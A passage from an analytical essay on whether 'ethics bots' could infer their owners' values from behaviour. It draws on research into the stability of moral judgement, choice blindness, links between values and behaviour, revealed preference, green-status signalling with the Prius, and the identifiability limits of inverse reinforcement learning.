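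In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's dilemmas, 14% of judgements changed sides within a week. If we ignore ratings at the midpoint of the scale, a person's two answers to the same dilemma agreed about 86% of the time, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 92% on how accurately a single answer can be predicted.

The ceiling on a bot's accuracy can be well above or below the average for a particular owner. In the controversial kidney cases, some people always chose the same patient, and others chose each patient half the time. A bot could almost always predict the first group's choices, but it could do no better than chance with the second.

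The 85% ceiling also holds only if the departures are random. If someone tends to judge more harshly late at night, a model that knows the time can predict some of the departures and do better than 85%. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong list tiredness, mood, alcohol and the wording of a case as possible influences on moral judgement, though studies disagree about several of them. A phone or car could record some of these, but predicting that a tired owner will judge harshly is not a good reason for the device to apply a harsher standard.

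### Defending an opinion one did not give

Moral opinions can seem even less stable when someone interferes with them. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) studied choice blindness, people's failure to notice that they have received something other than what they chose. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. Half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

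Participants completed a survey on a rigged clipboard. When they turned back to the first page, a slip of paper had come off, revealing new versions of some statements with the opposite meaning. Their ratings were unchanged, so someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted to. The researchers asked participants to read aloud and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed.

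Participants missed slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one. According to three people who read the transcripts without knowing the original ratings, 53% of participants argued clearly for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. Participants noticed more often when their opinions were extreme, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals of ratings at the very ends of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general did no better than others.

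Hall and colleagues consider whether such attitudes are real, but are reluctant to conclude that half the population has no views on the main moral issues. The experiment may partly show how far people trust a form they have just filled in. Someone who reads their own rating has good reason to believe it, and on a complicated issue they probably know arguments for both sides. The experiment did not test whether participants would have answered differently if simply asked again.

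Later work also suggests that the original opinion partly survives. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the trick with political statements in Argentina. Participants were less confident about the reversed answers than about the others even when they hadn't noticed the change, and the trick didn't affect how they intended to vote. Luttrell and Togans (2020), in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, note that attitudes tend to resist direct challenges better when people see them as moral. But a reversed form, unlike a direct challenge, doesn't warn people that they need to defend their view.

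Choice blindness is a particular problem for one of the Etzionis' safeguards, which is to have the bot show owners what it has learned and let them overrule it. If the bot's profile is wrong, some owners may accept it and even find reasons for it, so their approval would be weak evidence that the profile is right.

### Noise or a change of mind

People sometimes change their answers because they have heard a good argument, learned a new fact or thought a case through, and a device should then follow the new judgement. If the change was due to tiredness or a passing mood, the device should usually keep to the old one. Keswani and colleagues point out that it is often impossible to identify the reason for a change from the choices alone. The people in their study who relied increasingly on one feature may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have become tired of comparing eight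 features.

Asking people again later can help distinguish considered changes of judgement from random ones, which are more likely to reverse. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 241 of their participants to judge the dilemmas a third time, those who had changed sides between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of changing sides again. Most of the changes therefore don't appear to be settled conclusions.

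Another way is to ask people, and in the same study, 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about or discussing it. They accounted for only about 19% of the reversals, so they reversed their judgements hardly more often than the other participants. People may not know why their answers change, and the participants who defended opinions they had never held show how easily someone can produce a reason afterwards. An explanation is more convincing if it mentions something that a bot or a researcher can check, such as a new diagnosis in the family.

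Related judgements can also help show whether a person's values have changed. Vecchione and colleagues found that when young adults' values changed, the changes followed Schwartz's circle. Random errors in separate answers would not produce that pattern. If an owner starts to buy less meat, fly less and give to an environmental charity, the bot has better evidence of a new concern for nature than if only one of these changes. A reversal in a case that used to be easy is also more informative than a reversal in a close one, because people rarely change their answers to easy cases by chance.

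A bot that only counts choices has to trade accuracy against speed. Suppose again that the owner gives their usual answer 85% of the time. If the bot goes by the latest choice alone, it will identify the usual answer 85% of the time. Going by the majority of the last five choices raises that to about 97%, but after a real change of mind the bot will typically need at least three new choices before it switches. Three unusual choices in a row would happen by chance only about once in 300 times if the owner's lapses are independent of one another, though in a bad week they may not be independent.

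Some methods for training AI on people's preferences give recent choices more weight, and others assume that some choices are mistakes. Keswani and colleagues note that the first approach suits real changes in preferences and the second suits noise, so designers have to know which they are dealing with. Counting choices also requires similar cases to recur. Choices about thermostats and shopping recur often enough, but an owner may meet a stranded motorist only once in several years. For rare decisions, it would be simpler to let owners tell the device that they have changed their mind.

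Owners who are truly undecided pose a different problem. Someone can order pasta one day and pizza the next without needing a reason, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that people expect moral judgements to change only for a reason. Boerstler and colleagues add that patients care which of them is chosen even if the person deciding is indifferent. A device that always followed its owner's usual answer would be more consistent than the owner, but it would turn a slight leaning into a rule. For example, if someone stops for 45% of stranded motorists, their car would never stop. If the car instead stopped at random 45% of the time, it would help as many people as its owner does, but it would match the owner's choice only about half the time.

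## How closely behaviour follows values

The Etzionis prefer behaviour to questionnaires partly because attitudes correlate poorly with behaviour. But a correlation is the same in both directions, so a weak one would make behaviour an equally poor guide to attitudes. That would cast doubt on premise 3 of the argument, that behaviour expresses values.

The classic estimate, from a 1969 review by the psychologist Allan Wicker, is that attitudes rarely account for as much as 10% of the variance in observed behaviour (quoted in Schwarz, 2007). Explaining 10% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32. At that correlation, someone who acts greener than 84% of people would be expected to have greener attitudes than only about 62% of them.

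The Etzionis could reply that behaviour may reflect values well, but people describe their values badly in questionnaires because they want to look good or have never thought about them. Urban and Kaiser (2022), in *Environmental Attitudes in 28 European Countries Derived From Atheoretically Compiled Opinions*, cite two studies that fit this reply. In one, most participants said everyone is responsible for picking up litter, but only a minority picked any up. In the other, most of a Swiss sample said they generally act in an environmentally friendly way, but only a minority reported turning down the thermostat when they left home for more than four hours.

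We can test the reply without asking anyone about their values. If two acts each correlate at 0.9 with the same value and have nothing else in common, they should correlate with each other at 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9). *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Relationships between Pro-Environmental Behaviours* (Ciocîrlan, Baird and Rowe, 2025) found an average correlation of only 0.16 between environmental acts. By the same reasoning, each act would correlate at about 0.4 with whatever the acts share. Better questionnaires about values would not change that figure, so a single act seems to be a weak sign of a general concern for the environment.

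### Which values show in behaviour

Some values are easier to see in behaviour than others. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) compared Schwartz's ten values with common, recurring behaviours that express them.

| Link with behaviour | Values |
|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation, tradition |
| Moderate | Hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction |
| Marginal | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

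Universalism, which includes protecting nature, is in the middle group. Benevolence, which an ethics bot would need in order to decide whether to lend the car to a friend, is in the bottom group.

Bardi and Schwartz think social norms explain much of the difference. Most people help their friends and relatives because others expect it, even if they don't care much about helping. Nobody expects people to go skydiving, so those who do mostly want excitement. Values may therefore motivate behaviour even where norms make the link hard to see. Bardi and Schwartz also found that behaviours form much the same pattern of conflicts and affinities as values do, which suggests that values influence what people do.

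This is a problem for the Etzionis' division between law and personal choice. They let the bot decide whatever the law doesn't, but custom governs many of those choices. A record of birthday presents, office collections and lifts for colleagues might reveal more about what an owner's friends expect than about how generous the owner is.

Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, found that a value and everyday behaviour are more closely related among people who consider that value important. This was also true of behaviour that circumstances strongly constrain, such as the share of their spending that went on clothing and footwear. A bot might therefore read a committed environmentalist's values quite well from their purchases. For someone who cares little about the environment, differences in how green their purchases are would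 mostly reflect other things.

Like many studies in this field, Lee and colleagues' relied on people's reports of their own behaviour. People like to appear consistent, and *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* notes that values are more closely related to the behaviour people report than to what they actually do or what others say they do. The published correlations are therefore probably higher than those a bot would find using purchases and sensor data.

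In *Personal values and sustained attention as predictors of children's helping behavior*, Misgav, Shachnai and colleagues had 162 children aged 8 and 9 rank their values, then directly examined how much they helped. Children who put self-transcendence above self-enhancement helped more. But among some of the children, those who were worse at sustaining attention also helped more, which surprised the researchers. An observer who saw only the helping could have attributed it to kindness when it was related to poor attention.

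Helping others and refraining from harm also seem to be partly separate. *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors*, which includes a meta-analysis of both kinds of behaviour, finds that the values behind them overlap but also differ. A bot should therefore not conclude from an owner's honest tax returns that the owner would stop to help a stranded motorist.

### General attitudes and particular acts

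Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein attributed weak correlations like Wicker's to a mismatch between the attitudes and behaviour being measured. Researchers had often compared a general attitude with one particular act, which general attitudes predict poorly, as the study of 100 religious behaviours showed. Ajzen and Fishbein concluded that measures of attitude and behaviour should be equally general or equally specific. To predict whether a driver will turn off the engine at stops, researchers should ask about doing exactly that, because the driver's view of the environment is only one of many influences on the act.

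The arithmetic resembles the earlier calculation for averages of acts. If an attitude correlates at r with each single act, and the acts correlate at c with one another, the attitude correlates with the average of k acts at

r ÷ √(c + (1 − c)/k).

Suppose an attitude correlates at 0.30 with any single act (r), and the acts correlate with each other at 0.16 (c), the average for environmental acts. The attitude then correlates at 0.67 with the average of 20 acts, and the correlation approaches 0.75 as the number of acts grows. So Wicker's low figure for single acts is compatible with a close link between what people care about and how they behave overall. But the attitude's correlation with any one instruction to the car is still 0.30.

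### Kaiser's model

Florian Kaiser, a psychologist at Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg, explains the gap between words and deeds differently. He builds on the American psychologist Donald Campbell's idea that people reveal how much they care about a goal by the obstacles they overcome to reach it. Someone who gives up their car has overcome far more than someone who only says the environment is important, which takes almost no effort. Kaiser says these people differ in their "environmental attitude", by which he means a general commitment to protecting the environment. This is closer to a basic value than to an opinion about one particular thing.

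Kaiser, Arnold and Otto (2014), in *Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives and Protect the Environment Jointly and Compensatorily*, express the idea with an equation that psychologists also use to score tests of ability, where stronger pupils solve harder problems:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = strength of attitude − difficulty of the act.

Here p is the probability that the person does the act, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. Difficulty covers everything that makes the act harder or easier for people in general, including money, effort, inconvenience and disapproval.

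If a person's attitude has a strength of 1 and an act has a difficulty of −1, the right-hand side is 2. The odds are then e², or about 7.4 to 1, so p is 0.88. For an act of difficulty 3, the right-hand side is −2 and p is 0.12. When strength and difficulty are equal, the person does the act half the time. The table adds a less committed person and a more committed one.

| Strength of attitude | Act of difficulty −1 | Act of difficulty 1 | Act of difficulty 3 |
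|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

In this model, stating an opinion is an act, usually an easy one. Someone who agrees that everyone should pick up litter and then walks past a discarded can isn't necessarily a hypocrite, because agreeing is easier than picking it up. If most of the gap between words and deeds comes from a difference in difficulty, then both are evidence of the same commitment, and the Etzionis don't need to choose between them.

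The table also shows which acts a bot could learn from. The most committed person is only 1.1 times as likely as the middle one to do the easiest act, so an observer who sees it done learns almost nothing about which of the two did it. The hardest act is more informative, because the most committed person is 4.2 times as likely to do it. Omitting the easiest act is informative too, since the middle person is 6.6 times as likely as the most committed one to omit it. Avoiding Styrofoam cups, one of the habits in the Etzionis' example, is probably weak evidence in a town where few shops sell them.

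Norms and defaults affect how difficult an act is, sometimes greatly. In Kaiser and colleagues' example of organ donation, about 10% of people become donors if they have to opt in and about 90% if they have to opt out. If we treat these figures as the probabilities of one typical person, the two procedures differ in difficulty by 4.4 units, more than the difference between the easiest and hardest acts in the table. Kaiser and colleagues argue that the opt-out default only removes an obstacle and doesn't itself make people donate, since people without some goodwill towards donation would still opt out.

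Another of their examples is turning off the engine at red lights, one of the things the Etzionis want the car to do. In Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, 2% of drivers did so, compared with 12% to 15% in two German cities and 41% in Zürich. Unlike Dutch traffic lights, German and Swiss ones showed yellow before they turned green, which gave drivers time to restart. Switzerland had also run a large public campaign and put up signs to remind drivers. If drivers in these cities cared equally about the environment, someone who turned off the engine at half of the red lights in Zürich would do so at only about 3% of them in Eindhoven.

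But we don't know that they cared equally. The equation contains only the difference between strength and difficulty, so if we add 2 to a person's strength and 2 to the difficulty of every act, all the probabilities stay the same. Researchers can estimate difficulty from how many other people do each act, but a bot with only its owner's records couldn't, so it couldn't tell a committed driver in Eindhoven from an indifferent one in Zürich.

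The device may also change how hard an act is. An owner who never turns off the engine at traffic lights, because doing it by hand is a nuisance, might be happy for the car to do it automatically. Kaiser and colleagues mention a study of office heating at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, in which employees tolerated a small drop in the default temperature, from 20°C to 19°C, but objected to 18°C or 17°C. An owner's past driving would show what they did when the act was harder, and a bot would have to adjust for that.

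### One scale or several clusters

If environmental attitude means whatever makes people do green things, then behaviour expresses it by definition. The model could still be false, because a single strength of attitude for each person and a single difficulty for each act may not be enough to account for what people do. Many psychologists expect something more complicated, for example that attitudes matter only when an act is neither very easy nor very hard.

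Kaiser and colleagues tested three such alternatives with 3,338 people. Attitude and behaviour correlated at 0.54, and the link was about equally strong for easier and harder acts, except for acts that more than 95% or fewer than 5% of people did. But attitude scales in this research usually consist mostly of reported past behaviour, so a correlation like this may partly show that people report their behaviour consistently.

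Urban and Kaiser tested the model on a survey not designed for it. They used the answers that 27,998 people in 28 European countries gave to 20 questions. Thirteen of the questions asked for opinions and seven asked about behaviour, such as driving less. They let each answer's difficulty vary by country and combined all 20 answers into one score per person. In every country, people with higher scores were more inclined to buy green products.

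Answers to the questions about green products fit the expected scale, on which buying is harder than being willing to buy. In each country, between 37% and 65% of people were willing to pay a little more for such products but had not bought any with an environmental label in the past month. At most 2.4% had bought some without being willing to pay more. Both answers are self-reports, however. Urban and Kaiser also cite research in which people with stronger attitudes used less electricity, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what people say about their behaviour.

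Kaiser and colleagues conclude that the model holds for about 95% of people, which is less impressive than it sounds because the model allows exceptions. *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model* explains that the model predicts only the probability of an act. A person of strength 1 can therefore skip an easy act and do a hard one and still fit the model, provided this doesn't happen too often.

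For the same reason, acts on a single scale need not correlate strongly. Suppose people's strengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and half of them do each of two acts. The model predicts a correlation of only about 0.17 between the acts, almost exactly the average that Ciocîrlan and colleagues found. As with the seminary students, the correlation is lower when one act is much harder than the other. So the low average doesn't refute Kaiser, but it does confirm that one act predicts another poorly.

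A correlation that depends on the subject of the acts as well as their difficulty would be evidence against a single scale. Ciocîrlan and colleagues looked for this in 1,872 correlations from 26 studies, sorting the acts into six domains. The table gives the averages most relevant to a bot, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Pair of domains | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
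| Saving energy, with other ways of saving energy | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| Managing resources, with other ways of managing resources | 0.23 | 0.11 to 0.37 |
| Saving energy and saving water | 0.30 | 0.09 to 0.54 |
| Saving energy and managing resources | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| Transport and saving energy | 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.21 |
| Transport and managing resources | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.25 |
| Saving energy and civic action | 0.11 | 0.06 to 0.16 |

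"Managing resources" includes recycling and buying green products, and "civic action" includes donating to environmental organisations.

Ciocîrlan and colleagues conclude that acts in the same domain are more closely related than acts in different domains, but that there may also be a general tendency behind all of them. The general tendency is the safer conclusion, because no pair of domains had a reliable negative correlation. The evidence for grouping by domain is weaker, since the intervals for most pairs overlap and energy saving was at least as closely related to water saving as to other ways of saving energy. This may be because people save both mostly at home, with the same taps, appliances and bills, in which case household acts would be a more natural group than energy-saving or water-saving acts.

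Green travel is somewhat separate from other green behaviour, which is a problem for a car that uses its owner's shopping to infer their values. The correlation between managing resources well and travelling green is 0.13, so someone who manages resources better than 84% of people should travel greener than only about 55% of them. The studies also mostly measured choices such as flying less or taking the bus, so they don't show whether green shoppers drive in a greener way.

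Better measurement would raise these figures somewhat. Correlations were about 0.23 higher when researchers measured both acts the same way, for example by asking how often people did each, than when they asked how often people did one but only whether they did the other. A bot could count every act in comparable units. But 20 of the 26 studies relied on self-reports, which probably inflated the correlations. Results also varied so widely across studies that the average correlation of 0.16 may not describe any particular group well.

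If concern for the environment produced the correlations, they should be stronger between acts that people do mainly for the environment than between acts they might do to save money or keep fit. Ciocîrlan and colleagues found no clear difference, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. They also had to guess people's motives from the acts.

### When one good act affects the next

An act can be a sign of a person's existing values, but it can also affect their other acts. Psychologists call it spillover when doing one green thing makes someone more or less likely to do another. In one experiment that Ciocîrlan and colleagues describe, a campaign to get hotel guests to reuse their towels also led them to turn off the lights more often. In another, a campaign got households to use less water, but they then used more energy.

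Positive spillover could arise because people who recycle begin to see themselves as environmentalists and try to act accordingly. Negative spillover could be moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel entitled to behave worse afterwards.

The experiments give little reason to expect much spillover of either kind. According to Ciocîrlan and colleagues, a 2019 meta-analysis by Maki and colleagues found a small positive effect on what people intended to do next but a small negative effect on what they did. So a study that measured only intentions would have got the direction of the effect on behaviour wrong.

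Moral licensing is better known and more doubtful. In 2009, Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues reported that people who had written about themselves in flattering words gave less to charity afterwards. In 2014, Irene Blanken and colleagues reported three attempts to replicate findings from that work, all of which failed. Their meta-analysis of 91 studies, published the following year, found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. This would mean that the typical person who has just been reminded of their own goodness behaves worse than about 62% of people who haven't. However, published studies had found larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals preferred positive results, so the true effect is probably smaller.

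Negative spillover is compatible with the positive correlations between green acts, because the correlations compare different people, while the experiments test how one act affects what similar people do next. A woman who cares about the environment may recycle more and drive less than her neighbour, yet drive slightly more than usual on the day she recycles. Her bot can correctly treat the recycling as evidence of her general concern, but not as a sign that she will act especially green later that day.

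## Why the same behaviour fits many different values

One person turns the heating down to protect the climate and another does it to save money, but their thermostats record the same temperature. This is an example of the identification problem, which is that different combinations of values, beliefs and habits can produce the same behaviour. The problem casts doubt on premise 4 of the Etzionis' argument, that an observer can infer values from behaviour.

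### From choices to a ranking

Economists have been working backwards from choices since Samuelson's proposal of 1938. If someone takes A when they could have afforded B, economists call A directly revealed preferred to B. Chains count too: if the person also takes B over C, then A is indirectly revealed preferred to C. Hal Varian, building on theorems that Sydney Afriat published in 1967, turned this into a test called the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP:

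if A is revealed preferred to B, directly or through a chain, the person never chooses B when A would have cost less.

When people choose within ordinary budgets, their choices pass this test if and only if some well-behaved ranking of the options could have produced them all. An observer can construct such a ranking without knowing anything about the person's thoughts.

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, applied the test to generosity. They had 176 economics students divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous student, eight or eleven times each, and paid out one decision at random. The tokens' value varied between decisions. In one, the student dividing them had 75 tokens, each worth two points if kept and one if given away. In another, each was worth one point if kept and two if given away.

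Suppose a student keeps 10 tokens in the first case and 65 in the second. She gets 20 points and the other student gets 65 in the first case, and these amounts are reversed in the second. Each time she had more than enough tokens to choose the other result, so no ranking of the results fits both choices.

Hardly any students made inconsistent choices. Eighteen violated GARP or either of two related axioms, and for 14 of them a tiny change in one choice would have removed the problem. The test was reasonably demanding, since 78% of simulated students who chose at random failed it with eight decisions and 95% with eleven. The students' rankings differed greatly. About 23% kept everything, 14% always gave both people the same number of points, and 6% gave the tokens to whoever would gain most from them. The rest fit one of these types less exactly.

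A few choices about sharing tokens revealed a pattern that could predict further choices of the same kind, which is good news for an ethics bot in one respect. But the students made all their decisions in one session. Blanco and colleagues had much less success when they used students' behaviour in one game to predict their behaviour in another.

### What a ranking leaves out

People can rank options the same way for different reasons, so a ranking alone doesn't show what someone values. A student who always splits the points equally may dislike inequality, follow a rule from childhood, or guess that the experimenters hope to see fairness. Students with these different motives might behave differently if the recipient were a rich stranger or nobody could see the result. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory starts from choices and treats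 the ranking as a formal representation of them. In the older theory of utility, the ranking described something that led to the choice, such as the pleasure a person expected.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made the best-known criticisms of the newer approach. In "Rational Fools" (1977), quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he objects that economists expect one ranking of preferences to represent a person's interests, their welfare, their idea of what should be done and their actual choices, even though these can differ. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, trace his argument to a distinction between self-interest, sympathy and commitment. A woman who gives to a refugee charity because the news upsets her acts from sympathy, and giving makes her feel better. A man who gives because he thinks it is right, though it makes him no happier,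 acts from commitment. Their bank records look the same, but she may stop giving when the refugees are no longer in the news.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, goes further and argues that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something beyond the choices, such as the person's aims or norms. In his example, a dinner guest likes apples but thinks it rude to take the last one. She would take an apple if there were two in the basket, but goes without when there is only one. From her choices alone, she seems to prefer an apple to nothing and also nothing to an apple, which violates the axioms of revealed preference.

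The menu can also change what a person believes. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would leave if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. He still likes tea just as much, but he has learned something about his host from the extra option.

Economists can restore consistency by treating "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" as different options. But an observer has to know the norm to see that this distinction matters and, say, the colour of the basket doesn't. If observers could draw any distinctions they liked, no option would ever come up twice and every series of choices would count as consistent.

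An ethics bot would have the same difficulty learning people's values from their shopping, because receipts show what people bought but not what else was on the shelf.

### Defaults and lack of money

An act is evidence for one value over another only if people with the first value are more likely to do it. In terms of odds,

odds after the act = odds before × (chance of the act given the first value ÷ chance of the act given the second).

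Suppose an electricity company puts all its customers on a renewable tariff, and 95% of those who care about the environment keep it, as do 90% of the rest. The ratio of these rates is 1.06, so being on the tariff is almost no evidence that a customer cares about the environment. If customers instead had to sign up, and 20% of the first group and 4% of the second did, the ratio would be 5. The bill may look identical in both cases, so a bot would need to know how the customer came to have the tariff. The same doubt applies to the Alcoa employees whose health insurance stayed unchanged.

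Lack of money can also make people with different values act alike. A man who has no car and never flies has a small carbon footprint, but perhaps he can't afford to drive or fly. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travellers' goals from their journeys, warns that these methods can mistake people's beliefs and constraints for goals when the data leave out something relevant. A program without data on income might infer that this man likes buses. If he then inherited money and bought a car, the program would give the car the wrong instructions.

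### Three reasons to buy a Prius

The Etzionis took a Prius as one sign that a person highly values the environment. Suppose a buyer's main motive is protecting the environment, saving money (thrift), or being seen as green. The table uses invented numbers for how common each motive is and how likely a person with that motive is to do each of three things.

| | Environment | Thrift | Being seen as green |
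|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before any evidence | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Chance of buying a Prius | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| **Probability after the purchase** | **0.38** | **0.31** | **0.31** |
| Chance of keeping a cooler home in winter | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| **Probability after both acts** | **0.47** | **0.38** | **0.15** |
| Chance of an anonymous donation to an environmental charity | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
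| **Probability after all three acts** | **0.84** | **0.11** | **0.04** |

To update the probability of each motive, we multiply it by the chance that someone with that motive would do the act. For the Prius this gives 0.030, 0.024 and 0.024, which add up to 0.078. Dividing each number by this total gives 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31. The purchase barely changes what we should believe about the buyer's motive, because people with any of the three motives are about equally likely to make it.

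The donation has a much larger effect, because it costs money and nobody sees it. On its own, it would raise the probability of the environmental motive from 0.30 to 0.72. Five purchases, each as informative as the Prius, would raise it only to 0.70, even if they were independent. The cooler home helps rule out the wish to be seen, but it can't distinguish concern for the environment from thrift. Even if a thermostat recorded a thousand cool evenings, the odds between these two motives would still be 3 to 4, as at the start. A few well-chosen items of information may therefore give a bot better evidence of a person's motives than thousands of others would.

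The motives matter because they call for different car settings. A thrifty owner would want the car to turn off the engine at stops and use less air conditioning, since both save fuel, but wouldn't pay extra for cleaner fuel. An owner who wants to be seen as green has little reason to want any of these settings, since few people would notice them. After observing the Prius and the cooler home, a bot could be 85% confident that its owner wants the engine off at stops, because two of the motives favour it, but only 47% confident that its owner wants the cleaner fuel.

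The calculation doesn't account for the many buyers who have several motives at once. It also requires knowing how likely people with each motive are to do each act, which a bot can't learn from one owner's records.

### Buying to be seen

Prius buyers have named the third motive themselves. In a survey that the New York Times reported in 2007, 57% said their main reason for choosing the car was that it "makes a statement about me". The environment came last among the five most common reasons.

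In *Going Green to Be Seen* (2010), Griskevicius, Tybur and Van den Bergh tested whether a desire for status makes people choose green products. In the first of three experiments, 168 students chose between equally priced green and more luxurious versions of a car, a household cleaner and a dishwasher. Some first read a story about starting a job with a chance of promotion, which was meant to arouse a desire for status. Of these, 55% chose the green car, compared with 37% of the others.

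The other two experiments suggested why. The story increased students' preference for green products when they imagined shopping in a store, but not when they imagined shopping alone online. It also increased that preference when the green product cost about 20% more than the alternative, but not when it cost less. Griskevicius and colleagues concluded that a costly green purchase shows others that the buyer is generous and can afford it. They cite earlier research in which people associated public transport with low status because it suggested that the traveller couldn't afford anything else.

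These experiments now look doubtful. *Collaborative registered replication of Griskevicius et al. (2010)* (Lazarevic, Wagge and colleagues, 2025) repeated the first one with 3,774 people in six countries and found no effect. The story used in the experiment may not have aroused enough desire for status, since the one site that checked found a far weaker response than the original study had. But *When Does Being Watched Change Pro-Environmental Behaviors in the Laboratory?*, which didn't depend on that story, also found no effect of visibility on green purchases or donations in three experiments with 735 American students.

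Car registrations provide better evidence because they record what people bought. Sexton and Sexton (2011), in *Conspicuous Conservation*, compared the Prius with the Honda Civic Hybrid in Colorado and Washington State. Both cars had nearly the same environmental rating, but the Prius had a shape of its own while the Civic Hybrid looked like an ordinary Civic. Sexton and Sexton measured how green each postal area was by its support for the Democratic Party. In its simplest form, their estimate of the effect of being seen is

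(Prius share in green areas − Prius share in other areas) − (Civic Hybrid share in green areas − Civic Hybrid share in other areas).

The Prius gained disproportionately in green areas, while the Civic Hybrid was less common there than expected. If buyers cared only about the environment, both cars should have gained about equally. Sexton and Sexton attribute about 33% of the Prius's market share in Colorado and 10% in Washington to its value as a signal. Their published article, Sexton and Sexton (2014), *Conspicuous conservation*, estimates that buyers would pay between $430 and $4,200 for that signal, depending on where they live. *The value of environmental status signaling*, which also uses the car's unusual shape, estimates $587, or 4.5% of the car's value.

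Sexton and Sexton took account of differences in income, population density and local dealers, but there may be other explanations, such as neighbours recommending the car to one another. Even if the estimates are right, they describe areas, so they can't show which buyers wanted to be seen. People who want status also don't always buy green products. Gladstone and Bellezza (2024), in *Sustainability Across the Status Spectrum*, also describe research in which such people often chose harmful luxuries, such as leather from endangered animals.

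A bot would have to interpret the same purchase differently in different places. Sexton and Sexton estimate that the signal is worth more than twice as much in Denver as in the average Colorado community. Suppose people who want to be seen as green are therefore twice as likely to buy a Prius there, so their chance in the table rises from 0.08 to 0.16. If nothing else changed, buying a Prius would slightly lower the probability that the buyer's motive was the environment, from 0.30 to 0.29.

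### Inferring goals from actions

Computer scientists call their version of this task inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and learns to act in ways that earn a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, and researchers have since used the method to predict how people will move and to guide self-driving cars.

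The program needs an assumption about how people turn goals into actions. A common one is that they are noisily rational:

chance of an action ∝ e^(α × expected value of the action).

If α is 0, the person acts at random. As α grows, they choose the best action more and more reliably.

Even with this assumption, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that an observer can add a bonus for entering any situation and still predict the same behaviour, as long as they subtract a matching amount for leaving it. A commuter who only wants to get home will drive the same route as one who also enjoys joining the motorway but equally dislikes leaving it. If people choose perfectly, observers can resolve most of this ambiguity by watching them in enough different settings.

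People also make mistakes, which causes a more serious ambiguity. Suppose Leo turns off his heating before work on calm mornings but leaves it on when he is rushed. The table gives four explanations that each fit every recorded morning.

| Leo's goal | How he acts on it | What he would want the thermostat to do on a rushed morning |
|---|---|---|
| To save energy | He forgets when rushed | Turn the heating off |
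| To come home to a warm house after a rushed morning, and otherwise to save energy | Perfectly | Leave it on |
| None | He acts out of habit | Either |
| To waste energy | He defeats his own purpose except when rushed | Leave it on |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They call whatever turns a person's goals into behaviour a planner, so that

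planner(goal) = behaviour.

An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both the goal and the planner that turns the goal into behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any goal, because one possible planner ignores the goal and always produces that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict the person perfectly, so more data of the same kind can't help.

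The last two explanations of Leo's behaviour seem absurd, and a natural response is to prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner together, and argue as follows:

1. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself.
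2. "He wants exactly what he does" and "he has no goal and just does this" need only that description and a few extra lines. They are therefore among the simplest explanations.
3. A sensible explanation also has to specify which acts are mistakes and how serious they are, so it is probably longer.
4. Any explanation can be turned into one with the opposite goal by putting a minus sign in front of both the goal and the planner. This adds almost nothing to its length.

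So a program that favoured simple explanations would tend to conclude that Leo never makes mistakes, or that he wants nothing. Simplicity would also give it almost no basis for choosing "save energy" over "waste energy". The third step is less secure than the others, since Armstrong and Mindermann support it with informal arguments and call it a conjecture. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a strange one in which the true explanation was the shortest.

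People judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so the result is weaker than it may sound. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as sensible behaviour, and that these don't come from observation alone. An ethics bot could use such assumptions too, but someone would have to choose them, and the owner's behaviour couldn't show whether the choice was right.

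### Assumptions about mistakes

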